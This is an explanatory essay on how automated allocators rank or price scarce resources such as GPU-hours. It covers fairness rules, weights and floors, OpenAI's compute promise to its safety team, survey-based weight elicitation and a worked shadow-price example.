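# How automated allocators should rank or price competing requests for compute and other scarce resources

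## What an allocator decides, and an example to work with

An allocator is a program or AI system that decides which requests get how much of a scarce resource. The resource may be compute (hours on AI chips), donated kidneys, food for food banks or a health service's budget. In each case, people ask for more than there is, and nobody can increase the supply in time. A *request* is a demand for a stated amount of the resource, usually with a time and a claimed value. The *claimant* making the request may be a person, a team or an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own).

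People have long used committees, queues and lotteries to allocate scarce resources, and computers have divided their own processor time among waiting jobs for decades. More recently, programs have begun to allocate resources that a company's plans depend on, among claimants who disagree about what those plans should be.

### Serving, ordering and charging

Allocation involves three decisions that are easy to confuse: whether to serve a request, in what order to serve the accepted requests, and what to charge for them. Many allocators make only one or two of these decisions.

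Runway, which trains video generation models, has an allocator that admits and orders jobs without charging for them. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how it works. Before a job starts, a program checks it against a quota of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Teams with critical work own reserved quotas, and the GPUs they leave idle are lent to a shared queue, where a priority number determines the order of jobs. In the paper's example, a training run has priority 1000 and a routine evaluation has 500. When an owner wants its GPUs back, the program stops jobs in the shared queue, starting with the lowest priority and, among equals, those that have run for the shortest time. Stopping a running job so that another can use its resources is called *preemption*. The paper compares the system to a parking garage where anyone may use an empty reserved space but risks being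 towed. The owner may have to wait 20 to 30 minutes before its job is running.

If a company sells GPU-hours at a posted price to anyone who will pay, and sets that price high enough, the price determines who gets served and there is no queue to order. Other rules, such as usage caps, use neither price nor rank. In late March 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began to limit how much its customers could use between 5 and 11 on weekday mornings, Pacific time, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal story from April. Some customers complained that they hit the cap within the hour.

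### How AI companies ration compute

Demand for compute exceeds supply. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* reported in October 2026 that the research institute, where about 150 researchers use thousands of GPUs, has outstanding requests at any moment for two to three times the GPUs it has available. Renting one of NVIDIA's most advanced GPUs cost $4.08 an hour in April, up from $2.75 two months earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the world to have too little compute to meet all the demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. He said this when only some 10 or 20 million people were using AI agents.

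Google faces this too, even though it designs its own AI chips (tensor-processing units, or TPUs) and has enough of them to supply outside companies like Anthropic and Meta. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times in May 2026, cites current and former employees who described researchers competing for chips with paying customers and with Google's own search and cloud businesses. "Every TPU has three suitors," said Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher outside the company. Andrew Dai, who worked in Google's AI lab, wanted to build models that understand images better. He concluded that he would never get the compute for it there and left to found a company. He also recalled that in 2024 one large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work as a result.

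Dai and most of the others whom the report names now run or work for startups, so they have some reason to portray Google as a place where ideas don't get the resources they need. Google replied that a "rigorous, ongoing process" sends compute to its most important priorities and balances present customers against long-term research, which isn't much of a denial. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, says openly that the company is short of compute for now, and that its leaders put the needs of Google DeepMind, the AI lab, at the centre of these decisions because everything else builds on its models. The dispute is over whether the priorities are right. The allocation rule also changes what people ask for, which matters for any allocator. Dai says researchers who want more compute have learned to propose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version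 of Gemini, Google's main model.

Seniority gives limited protection against cuts to compute. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT. Less than two years later, he sent a note telling one of his teams that Google had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (October 2026). Shazeer left for OpenAI soon after the note; Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) places the announcement in June. It is unclear whether the cut drove him out, and the cut may have been correct if the other project was worth more. The Journal's story also says that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal allocation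 process for projects he thinks important, and that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August, was frustrated at how little compute went to long-term research.

At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, cites several people close to the company who said that researchers outside large language models were often refused credits or got too little to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January after the leadership rejected his appeals for more compute and staff. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, responded that long-term, foundational research still gets the majority of the company's compute. Both accounts could be true. If research on language models counts as foundational, most of the compute can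 go to foundational research while a researcher with a different idea gets none. Before a program can allocate compute by category, somebody has to define what each category includes.

Microsoft reportedly uses the opposite ranking to the one Google's researchers complain about. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, Microsoft executives told Business Insider that the company's own assistant, Copilot, gets chips before customers of its cloud service Azure do, even as cloud sales quotas rise by 30%. This account is second-hand, but it illustrates why "serve the business first" isn't a usable rule until someone specifies which business.

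### What changes when a program decides

In nearly all of these cases people made the choice, and people consider aims that nobody wrote down. An executive who is about to leave the safety team short of resources for a third month may notice, or a colleague may protest. A program works from its *objective*, a statement of what the people in charge want the allocation to achieve, written in a form the program can use. The allocation will serve any aim they left out only by luck. This makes allocation a small, concrete case of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want.

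An omission from an allocator's objective does more harm when the allocator acts faster. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's internal credit market for training chips, which reallocates about once a minute and replaced quarterly negotiations between people. At that pace, an allocator acts on its objective about 130,000 times between quarterly reviews. Speed also helps with repairs, because the next minute's allocation reflects any corrected number, but the hard part is spotting the omission in the first place.

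An omission from an allocation rule can look harmless but lead to an outcome nobody chose. NVIDIA describes a scheduler that calculates each team's fair share with no record of past use. Two teams can have the same priority and entitlements, yet one runs job after job while the other's job waits indefinitely. NVIDIA's remedy is to count recent use, so that a team's claim to spare capacity grows while it waits. *Computable Fairness* (2026) argues more broadly that when results feed back into later allocations, a system that optimises a single objective can turn small advantages into a lasting concentration of resources on a few agents. It seems right that this can happen, but how often it happens in AI companies is a separate question, and the paper's example of such a loop comes from predictive policing.

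Safety work is especially vulnerable to this kind of omission because it uses a lot of compute and brings in no revenue of its own. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI put the overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20%. An allocator whose objective counts only revenue would treat that overhead as waste.

Objectives usually go wrong through a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what people care about. Ai2 retells a story from a 2011 paper on scheduling about a search company that gave dedicated machines only to users who could guarantee high utilization. The users put infinite loops in their code, which raised utilization but presumably not the amount of useful work done.

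### A thousand GPU-hours

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 GPU-hours to give out, and four claimants want them. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. The company's managers have set a value on each claimant's hours.

| Claimant | GPU-hours requested | Value per GPU-hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customer serving | 400 | 10 |
| Training run | 500 | 6 |
| Safety evaluations | 200 | 4 |
| Exploratory research | 300 | 3 |
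| **Total requested** | **1,400** | |
| **Supply** | **1,000** | |

Requests exceed supply by 400 hours, so someone will get less than they asked for. The values have meaning only within the company. They reflect the managers' judgement that one hour of serving customers is worth two and a half hours of safety evaluations, and that judgement could be wrong. The table also leaves out a good deal, such as whether the training run is any use with 450 hours, or whether a new model must wait for the safety evaluations before it can go to customers. An allocator that uses only these numbers will ignore such facts.

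The simplest objective here is to maximize total value, which is each claimant's hours times the value per hour, added up across the four claimants. Managers who want something else have two basic tools, weights and floors. A *weight* is a number that sets how much one claimant's or goal's benefit counts against another's. With a weight of 2, an hour of safety evaluations would count for 8 instead of 4. A *floor* is an amount that a claimant or purpose must receive whatever the others would gain from it. OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for safety research was a floor. A large enough value elsewhere can outweigh a claim with any weight, but it cannot override a floor.

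There are two kinds of price. The *shadow price* of a GPU-hour is how much the objective would rise if one more hour were available, here a 1,001st. It is a calculated value that no one has to pay. A *clearing price* is a price at which the total amount requested equals the amount available. If hours were free, the four claimants would request 1,400 of them. As the price rises, claimants drop the hours that are worth less to them than they cost, until 1,000 remain. In simple cases the two prices are equal, which is why people hope that a price can lead claimants to serve an objective they have never read.

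One limit on this hope can be measured exactly. In a smaller example, an allocator has 10 hours to give out and two jobs that each need either six hours or nothing, with a value of 1 per hour. Prices calculated as if jobs could be split imply a total value of 10, but only one job fits, so the best achievable value is 6. The *duality gap* is the difference between the total value implied by ideal prices and the value of the best real allocation, in this case 4.

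Claimants can pay in money or in *credits*, a currency that can be spent only on the resource. Google Brain, one of the two labs that Google merged in 2023, gave its researchers credits to spend on chips, and the price of the chips moved with demand. Dai's former colleague Anna Goldie remembers teammates pooling their credits and spending those of whoever was asleep or on holiday.

We can judge the result by several standards. An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if it cannot make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. This is a weak test. If each claimant in the table cares only about its own hours, every split that uses all 1,000 hours and gives nobody more than they asked for will pass, including splits that the managers would hate. *Max-min fairness* is the rule that makes the worst-served claimant as well served as possible, giving the smallest share priority over all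 others. *Proportional fairness* is the rule that maximises the weighted sum of the logarithms of what claimants receive. Going from 10 hours to 20 therefore adds as much to a claimant's score as going from 200 to 400, so extra hours count for most when a claimant has few, and no one with a positive weight ends up with zero.

All of this assumes the numbers in the table were reported honestly. Here the managers set them, but claimants often supply their own. Ai2 used to let its researchers set the priority of their jobs, and eventually 100% of the scheduled jobs were marked high. A *truthful mechanism* is a set of rules under which no claimant gains by misstating a value or need. One way to build one is to charge each claimant an *externality payment*, equal to the loss its presence causes the others, as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism does. Suppose two teams want the only free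 machine, which is worth 9 to the first and 7 to the second. The first team gets it and pays 7, the value the second team loses because the first is there. If the first team claimed 20 instead of 9, it would still pay 7, and if it claimed 5, it would lose a machine worth more to it than the charge.

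## Turning human aims into weights, floors and limits

Even if every claimant is honest, managers have to tell the program how to compare one claimant's gain with another's, and which claims it may never trade away. Each answer takes a mathematical form, and managers who choose one without working through an example can commit themselves to a policy they would have rejected if someone had described it in words.

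### Adding up benefits

Suppose an allocator has 1,000 hours and two jobs, either of which could use all of them. The first produces 10 units of value per hour and the second 5. If the allocator maximizes total value, the first job gets every hour and the total is 10,000 units. Proportional fairness splits the hours 500/500, and the total falls to 7,500. Max-min fairness makes the two jobs' values equal, which takes about 333 hours for the first and 667 for the second, and the total falls to about 6,667.

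These three rules belong to one family, known as alpha-fairness, which *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) credits to a paper by Mo and Walrand from 2000. The allocator turns each claimant's benefit u into a score f(u) and maximizes the sum of the scores:

f(u) = u^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or log u when α = 1

The managers choose α (alpha), which can be any number from zero up. At zero, the score equals the benefit, so the allocator maximizes total benefit. At 1, the rule is proportional fairness, which Kelly introduced for communication networks in 1997. As α grows, the worst-off claimant counts for more, and the rule approaches max-min fairness, which *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) traces to the political philosophy of John Rawls. For the two jobs, the ratio of the first job's hours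 to the second's is 2^((1 − α)/α).

| α | Hours, first job | Hours, second job | Total value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (sum) | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 333 | 8,333 |
| 1 (proportional) | 500 | 500 | 7,500 |
| 2 | 414 | 586 | 7,071 |
| infinite (max-min) | 333 | 667 | 6,667 |

Every α-fair allocation is Pareto efficient, as *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) notes, so efficiency can't help a manager choose α. The usual criticism of α-fairness is that managers rarely know in advance which α suits their problem. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) offers a way to think about the choice. Suppose one claimant has three times as much as another. To give the poorer one an extra unit, the allocator will take up to one unit from the richer at α = 0, up to three at α = 1, and up to nine at α = 2. A manager can probably say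 how much she would take, even if she has no opinion about α. But her answers may not fit any single α. If she would take three units when the gap is threefold and only four when it is tenfold, the first answer implies an α of 1 and the second an α of 0.6.

The 500/500 split is odd because one job is twice as productive but gets no more hours. Since log(10x) equals log 10 plus log x, the yield per hour only adds a constant, which doesn't affect the split. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) lists this independence from units among the four axioms that proportional fairness satisfies. It's useful when claimants set their own values, because a team that claims 100 per hour instead of 10 still gets 500 hours. But it also removes the managers' own judgement of value, which they have to put back as a weight. A weight of 2 on the first job changes the split to 667/333.

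Max-min fairness is sensitive to units, and it has the awkward effect of giving the second job more hours because that job does less with them. If we instead measure each job against the most it could have achieved alone (10,000 and 5,000), max-min fairness also gives 500/500. So an instruction to help the worst-off claimant is incomplete unless it specifies how to measure "worst-off".

Another argument for proportional fairness is that it gives the same answer as the Nash bargaining solution, John Nash's 1950 account of how parties would divide something by agreement. In bargaining, each party measures its gains against what it would have if the talks failed. If the second job could produce 1,000 units of value somewhere else, the bargaining version gives it 600 hours and the first job 400. A company dividing its own chips probably doesn't want to reward teams for having good outside options,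 unless it aims to keep those teams from leaving.

### Claimants who need several resources

Jobs also need memory, storage and network capacity, in proportions that vary by job. A claimant's *dominant resource* is the resource for which its needs are the largest fraction of the total supply. *Dominant resource fairness* applies max-min fairness to these fractions. It gives every claimant the same fraction of its own dominant resource and makes that fraction as large as the supplies allow.

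*The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2026) has an example with three claimants and two resources, which we can call GPUs and memory. For every 1% of the GPUs, the first claimant needs 0.4% of the memory and the second needs 0.2%. For every 1% of the memory, the third needs 0.2% of the GPUs. Each claimant gets the same fraction of the resource it needs most. *Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2022) gives a formula for that fraction: add up the needs for each resource and divide 1 by the largest total. The needs total 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 for GPUs and 0.4 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.6 for memory, so the fraction is 1/2.2, or about 45%. The first two claimants each get 45% of the GPUs, and the third gets 45% of the memory and 9% of the GPUs. About 27% of the memory stays idle because nobody can use it without more GPUs.

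All three claimants do better than they would with a third of everything, and none would prefer another's bundle. Properties like these have made dominant resource fairness popular. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris and Agarwal, 2021) calls it the de facto policy for sharing several resources, as max-min fairness is for one. The paper also shows that claimants can gain by lying once their demands change over time. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) describes how users can get more by inflating their demands.

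People can also dispute whether the result is fair. *No justified complaints* (2011) proposes judging shares by the bottlenecks, the resources that run out. By that standard the third claimant has a grievance, because it holds only 9% of the GPUs, the only scarce resource, and its large share of memory doesn't leave the others short. More basically, dominant resource fairness ignores how valuable a job is. Managers can add weights, as *Per-Server Dominant-Share Fairness (PS-DSF)* (2016) does for each user, but then they need to know what a weight commits them to.

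### Weights, strict priorities and floors

A weight is an exchange rate. If the managers of the AI company with 1,000 GPU-hours give safety evaluations a weight of 2, they have agreed that five hours of evaluations (at 8 each) are worth four hours of serving customers (at 10 each). This rate stays the same on a quiet Sunday and on the day before a major release.

When the allocator maximizes a weighted sum, changing a weight also shifts the allocation in jumps. With no extra weight on safety, customers get 400 hours, the training run gets 500, safety evaluations get the remaining 100 of the 200 they asked for, and exploratory research gets nothing. If safety's weight drops below 0.75, an hour of it counts for less than an hour of research, and safety gets nothing. If the weight rises above 1.5, an hour of safety counts for more than an hour of training, and safety gets all 200 hours. Between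 those values the allocation stays the same, so managers who raise the weight from 0.8 to 1.4 will see no effect and may conclude that the setting is broken. Raising it from 1.4 to 1.6 then doubles the safety team's hours. The allocation changes more gradually if scores flatten out as hours increase, as a logarithm does.

*Strict priority* rules out trading one goal against another. The top goal gets everything it can use, and lower goals share what is left, however little the top goal gains and however much the others lose. In Runway's shared queue, a training run with a higher priority number than an evaluation goes first, whether its number is twice as high or higher by one. This is reasonable when the top goal can use only a limited amount. But if customers come first and suddenly ask for 1,000 hours of something trivial, the training run and the evaluations both stop. Managers can prevent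 that with a *cap*, an upper limit on what a claimant or purpose may receive.

A floor combines strict priority with weights. The claimant has strict priority over everyone without a floor until it reaches its own, then competes on weight. This suits aims where the first few hours matter far more than later ones, as they may for safety evaluations, and the allocator can calculate how much the floor sets back the other goals. A floor for one claimant also limits what the others can receive in total. If safety has a floor of 200 hours out of 1,000, everyone else shares 800. Floors can also conflict. If a company promised customers, the training run and the safety team their full requests, it would owe 1,100 hours but have only 1,000, and its managers would have to decide which promise to break first.

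### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI announced the best-known floor in AI in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". No program could have enforced this promise, because its wording doesn't specify what the 20% is a share of or when the compute is due.

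One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured a hypothetical 100,000 chips by that July, the team could have expected 20,000, 5,000, or as few as 1,000 of them in its first year.

The base is just as unclear. The phrase "secured to date" fixes it at July 2023, though a member of the team, quoted by OODA Loop, understood the promise as 20% of the company's compute. The difference matters because AI companies' compute grows quickly. If it doubles every year, 20% of the original amount is 5% of the total two years later. "Secured" could also include chips that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received.

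About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs between budgets. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year into the four years. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%. Another summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, adds that this was often on the oldest hardware.

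If the 1–2% is a share of the same base, then on the loosest of the three readings OpenAI was keeping its promise when it closed the team, which is a good reason to distrust the wording. A floor is also supposed to secure a team's compute without anyone influential having to argue for it. Kahn's sources said the team lost the only person with enough influence to do that when Ilya Sutskever, its other leader, withdrew from the company, though one source said the shortages were there from the beginning.

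An enforceable version might guarantee the team 5,000 current-generation chips every week, available within an hour of a request, with idle chips lent to others until the team wants them back. It would also name the people who can suspend the guarantee and require them to say when they do so. Runway's reserved quotas already work much like this.

### Asking people for weights

In most working systems, a committee picks the numbers. In the United States, for instance, committees set the weights in the scores that help decide who gets a donated lung. Committees also set weights for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, described the kidney exchange weights as often opaque and ad hoc, and tried to derive better ones from the public.

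They began by asking 100 people online which facts about patients an allocation policy should and should not consider. Age, health-related behaviour and general health ranked well above the rest, although the question had mentioned age as an example. The researchers gave each of the three two possible values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. These values produce eight different patients, who can be paired in 28 ways. Another 289 people chose which patient should get the kidney in each of the 28 pairs.

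Freedman and colleagues turned 8,092 choices into weights using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient type i a score p_i such that people choose i over j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). The young, healthy, light drinker scored 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer in remission scored 0.003. Under this model, people would choose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time.

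These scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over another, not how strongly they prefer that patient. A score four times as high therefore doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second. If everyone had a very slight preference for the same patient, the choice would be unanimous and the ratio would have no upper limit. The survey also didn't include choices between two patients of one type and three of another. Freedman and colleagues therefore gave strict priority to the number of transplants and used the weights only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then searches among the solutions with that many for the one with the highest total score.

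In simulations of five years of matching, the weighted and unweighted programs each matched about 62% of pairs. The unweighted program matched all eight patient types at roughly that rate, while the weighted one matched the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked one. Most of the difference was among pairs whose blood types already made them hard to match.

When the researchers then replaced the scores with nearly equal weights in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results barely changed. This is encouraging for anyone who has to set weights, since people can often agree on an order when they can't agree on numbers, but it depends on using the weights only to break ties. If the program could accept fewer transplants in exchange for higher-weighted patients, weights of 1 and 0.24 would let it save one patient of the top type instead of four of the next, while weights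 of 1 and 0.999 would not let it choose one over even two.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) went further and had the people affected by an allocator build it. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations that hand it out. Its dispatchers often chose recipients by convenience, and 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. Over a year, 23 people took part, including charity staff, volunteer drivers, donors and people from recipient organizations.

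Each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and several other factors. A program used the answers to fit a weight to each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose between those rules and the fitted weights without knowing which was which. Ten picked the fitted weights and five picked their own rules.

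When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. With 100 recipients, the one ranked first by a model gets 99 points, the second gets 98, and so on down to zero. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, on average giving the charity's staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Even the donors thought donors should count least, or tied for least. A human dispatcher makes the final choice from the top twelve recipients.

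Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The Gini index, which is 0 when all recipients get the same and 100 when one gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. The typical donation went to a poorer area (a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%) and travelled 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. Choosing recipients at random lowered the Gini index further, to 32, so the combination of poorer areas and shorter trips is better evidence than the drop in the index that the participants' weights were useful. But this was a simulation, in which no volunteer had to agree to any of the trips.

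The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organizations to speak for them, explaining that these clients know little about how deliveries work. An AI company would also have to choose whether to involve its customers directly or let others speak for them. Their requests appear in the objective as, for example, 400 GPU-hours at a value somebody else has set.

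### When the answers change

One member of the food charity's staff gave two different sets of weights. When she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations, and her choices gave travel time the most weight. When she wrote scoring rules, she favoured recipients in areas with low incomes and high poverty. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons because it was closer to what mattered in practice, but neither method shows which answers reflected her actual priorities.

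Psychologists have found effects like this for decades. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots. It argues that many stated preferences are constructed on the spot and that some answers have no preference behind them. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

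*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test for allocators. Participants chose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They gave the same answer about 99% of the time on easy cases, but departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time on controversial ones. Haste doesn't seem to explain these departures, since the unusual answers took longer in the larger of two studies. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed only slightly less often, on about 75%. Some of the disagreement comes from the fitting, since even models of an artificial respondent that followed fixed rules agreed only about 88% of the time.

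A weighted sum may also misrepresent how people make these decisions. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about who should get a kidney. Half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules, such as ignoring a factor until it reached some level, and four changed their minds during the interview. When designers ask people for weights, some of those people may want floors instead.

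People's answers can still be useful. Most of the instability that Boerstler and colleagues found was in close calls, where a person's own weights scored the two patients almost equally. Someone who is indifferent can answer differently each time and still have a consistent view. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some preferences are real. These, they suggest, can be recognized because they last over time, stay the same when the question is reworded, and predict what people do. Designers can repeat and reword questions, and give less weight to answers that change. Asking people both to choose between cases and to write a rule can also help them make up their minds. A volunteer in the food study had sometimes favoured large organizations and sometimes small ones, until she tried to write a rule and decided that size shouldn't matter.

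Repeating a question won't reveal that people understand it differently. If "urgent" means "before a customer notices" to one manager and "before the next release" to another, both can answer consistently, but the average of their weights will have no clear meaning. Repetition also doesn't address a problem with collecting preferences at all. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences can hold back distributive justice. A parent can rank the schools on a form but can't use it to ask for better ones. Similarly, a survey about how to divide 1,000 GPU-hours doesn't let respondents say that the training run shouldn't happen.

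Managers can check whether their uncertainty about a number affects the allocation. In the GPU-hours example, the allocation is the same for any safety weight between 0.75 and 1.5. If a manager's answers put the weight at 0.9 one week and 1.3 the next, she can ignore the difference. If they range from 1.3 to 1.7, she has to decide whether 100 GPU-hours should go to the training run or to safety evaluations, and it would be better to ask her that directly.

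## Computing shadow prices from the objective

Once managers have settled their values, weights and floors, an allocator can calculate what one more hour would be worth to the company and use that as the hour's price. It can then decide on each request separately by comparing the request's value with the price of the hours it would use.

### Deriving the price

Take the AI company with 1,000 GPU-hours, and write x₁ for the hours that go to customer serving, x₂ for the training run, x₃ for safety evaluations and x₄ for exploratory research. To maximize total value, the allocator has to solve this problem:

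maximize 10x₁ + 6x₂ + 4x₃ + 3x₄

subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≤ 1,000

No claimant can get less than zero hours or more than it requested (400, 500, 200 and 300).

Without the supply limit, the allocator would simply give everyone what they asked for. The limit makes each claimant's hours depend on everyone else's. A method that goes back to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange replaces the limit with a charge. The allocator may hand out as many hours as it likes, but it pays p for every hour above 1,000 and earns p for every hour it leaves unused. Adding this charge to the objective gives the *Lagrangian*:

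L = 10x₁ + 6x₂ + 4x₃ + 3x₄ + p(1,000 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

Collecting each claimant's terms gives:

L = (10 − p)x₁ + (6 − p)x₂ + (4 − p)x₃ + (3 − p)x₄ + 1,000p

L now has a separate term for each claimant, so the allocator can consider each request separately. If a claimant's value per hour is above p, every hour it gets raises L, so the allocator serves the request in full. If the value is below p, the claimant gets nothing. If the two are equal, any number of hours gives the same L.

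We still need to find p. A feasible allocation uses at most 1,000 hours, so the charge never reduces its L below its total value. For any given price, the largest L is therefore an upper limit on the value the company can achieve, and the best price is the one that makes this limit lowest.

| Price p | Hours served under the rule | Ceiling on total value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,400 | 8,700 |
| 3 | 1,100 to 1,400 | 7,500 |
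| 3.5 | 1,100 | 7,450 |
| 4 | 900 to 1,100 | 7,400 |
| 5 | 900 | 7,500 |
| 6 | 400 to 900 | 7,600 |

The lowest ceiling is 7,400, at a price of 4. At that price, customers get 400 hours, the training run gets 500 and research gets nothing. Safety evaluations break even, so the allocator can give them the remaining 100 hours. The total value is 4,000 + 3,000 + 400 = 7,400. This equals the ceiling, so the duality gap is zero and no other allocation can beat this one.

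The shadow price is 4, because a 1,001st hour would go to safety evaluations and add 4 to the objective. This price holds only for small changes. After 100 extra hours, the safety team would have everything it asked for, and the next hour would go to research, where it is worth 3. If the company lost more than 100 hours, it would have to start cutting the training run, and the price would rise to 6.

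If any hours are unused at the solution, the price of an hour is zero, a condition called *complementary slackness*. With 1,500 hours, the company could fill all 1,400 hours of requests, so one more hour would be worth nothing. An allocator that still charges for hours while chips sit idle is turning away useful work.

### What a floor costs

Suppose the managers now guarantee 200 hours for safety evaluations. This adds the constraint x₃ ≥ 200, with its own price, s. The Lagrangian gains the term s(x₃ − 200), and the safety team's term becomes (4 + s − p)x₃.

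| | No floor | Floor of 200 hours for safety |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customer serving | 400 | 400 |
| Training run | 500 | 400 |
| Safety evaluations | 100 | 200 |
| Exploratory research | 0 | 0 |
| Total value | 7,400 | 7,200 |
| Price of an hour | 4 | 6 |
| Price of the last hour of the floor | – | 2 |

The extra 100 hours for safety come from the training run, the least valuable work whose request the company was meeting in full. A 1,001st hour would now go back to training, so the price of compute is 6 an hour. The managers value safety evaluations at 4 an hour, 2 less than that price, so the price of the floor, s, is 2.

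The first 100 hours of the floor don't reduce total value, because the safety team would have got them anyway. Each of the next 100 hours moves from work worth 6 an hour to work worth 4, so total value drops by 200.

The floor works like a subsidy of 2 for every hour the safety team uses. The managers could get the same allocation by dropping the floor, announcing a price of 6 and offering the safety team a subsidy of slightly more than 2 an hour. A weight slightly above 1.5 on safety evaluations would do the same.

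The floor's shadow price also lets managers check the value they assigned to evaluations. If evaluations are worth 6 an hour or more, perhaps because a new model can't go to customers without them, the 4 in the table was wrong and the floor loses no value. If the managers stand by the 4, they are giving up 200 units of value for a guarantee and should be able to say why.

Floors and subsidies stop being equivalent when circumstances change. Suppose the training run becomes worth 9 an hour. With the floor, the safety team keeps its 200 hours, the price of compute rises to 9, and the price of the floor rises to 5. With a fixed subsidy of 2, an hour of evaluations counts for only 6, less than the training run's 9, so the safety team drops back to 100 hours. A floor fixes the number of hours but not the price per hour, and a subsidy does the reverse. For safety work the floor seems the better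 choice, provided that someone checks its price periodically.

### Letting claimants decide

The allocator can also announce the price, p per hour, and let each team choose how many hours to take, instead of using the price only in its own calculation. If every team picks the amount that gives it the most value after the charge, and the choices add up to exactly 1,000 hours, then no other allocation has a higher total value.

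If another allocation had a higher total value, it would still use no more than 1,000 hours, so the teams' total charge at price p would be no higher. Their total value after the charge would therefore be higher, and at least one team would prefer its hours in that allocation. But every team already picked the amount it liked best, so the better allocation can't exist.

This works whatever the teams' values look like, but it requires a price at which their choices add up to the supply. Such a price always exists in *convex* problems. With a single resource like this one, a problem is convex if claimants can take any fraction of an hour and each extra hour is worth no more to them than the one before. If jobs are indivisible, there may be no such price, as with the two six-hour jobs competing for 10 hours.

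The guarantee also requires that teams take the price as given and that one team's hours affect other teams only by using up supply. Most importantly, the resulting allocation maximizes the total of the values the teams act on, which may differ from the managers' values. If the safety team privately thinks an hour of evaluations is worth 8, it will take all 200 hours at a price of 4, regardless of the value in the managers' table. Prices therefore maximize the managers' objective only when the teams' valuations agree with it, or when the managers correct the difference with subsidies and charges.

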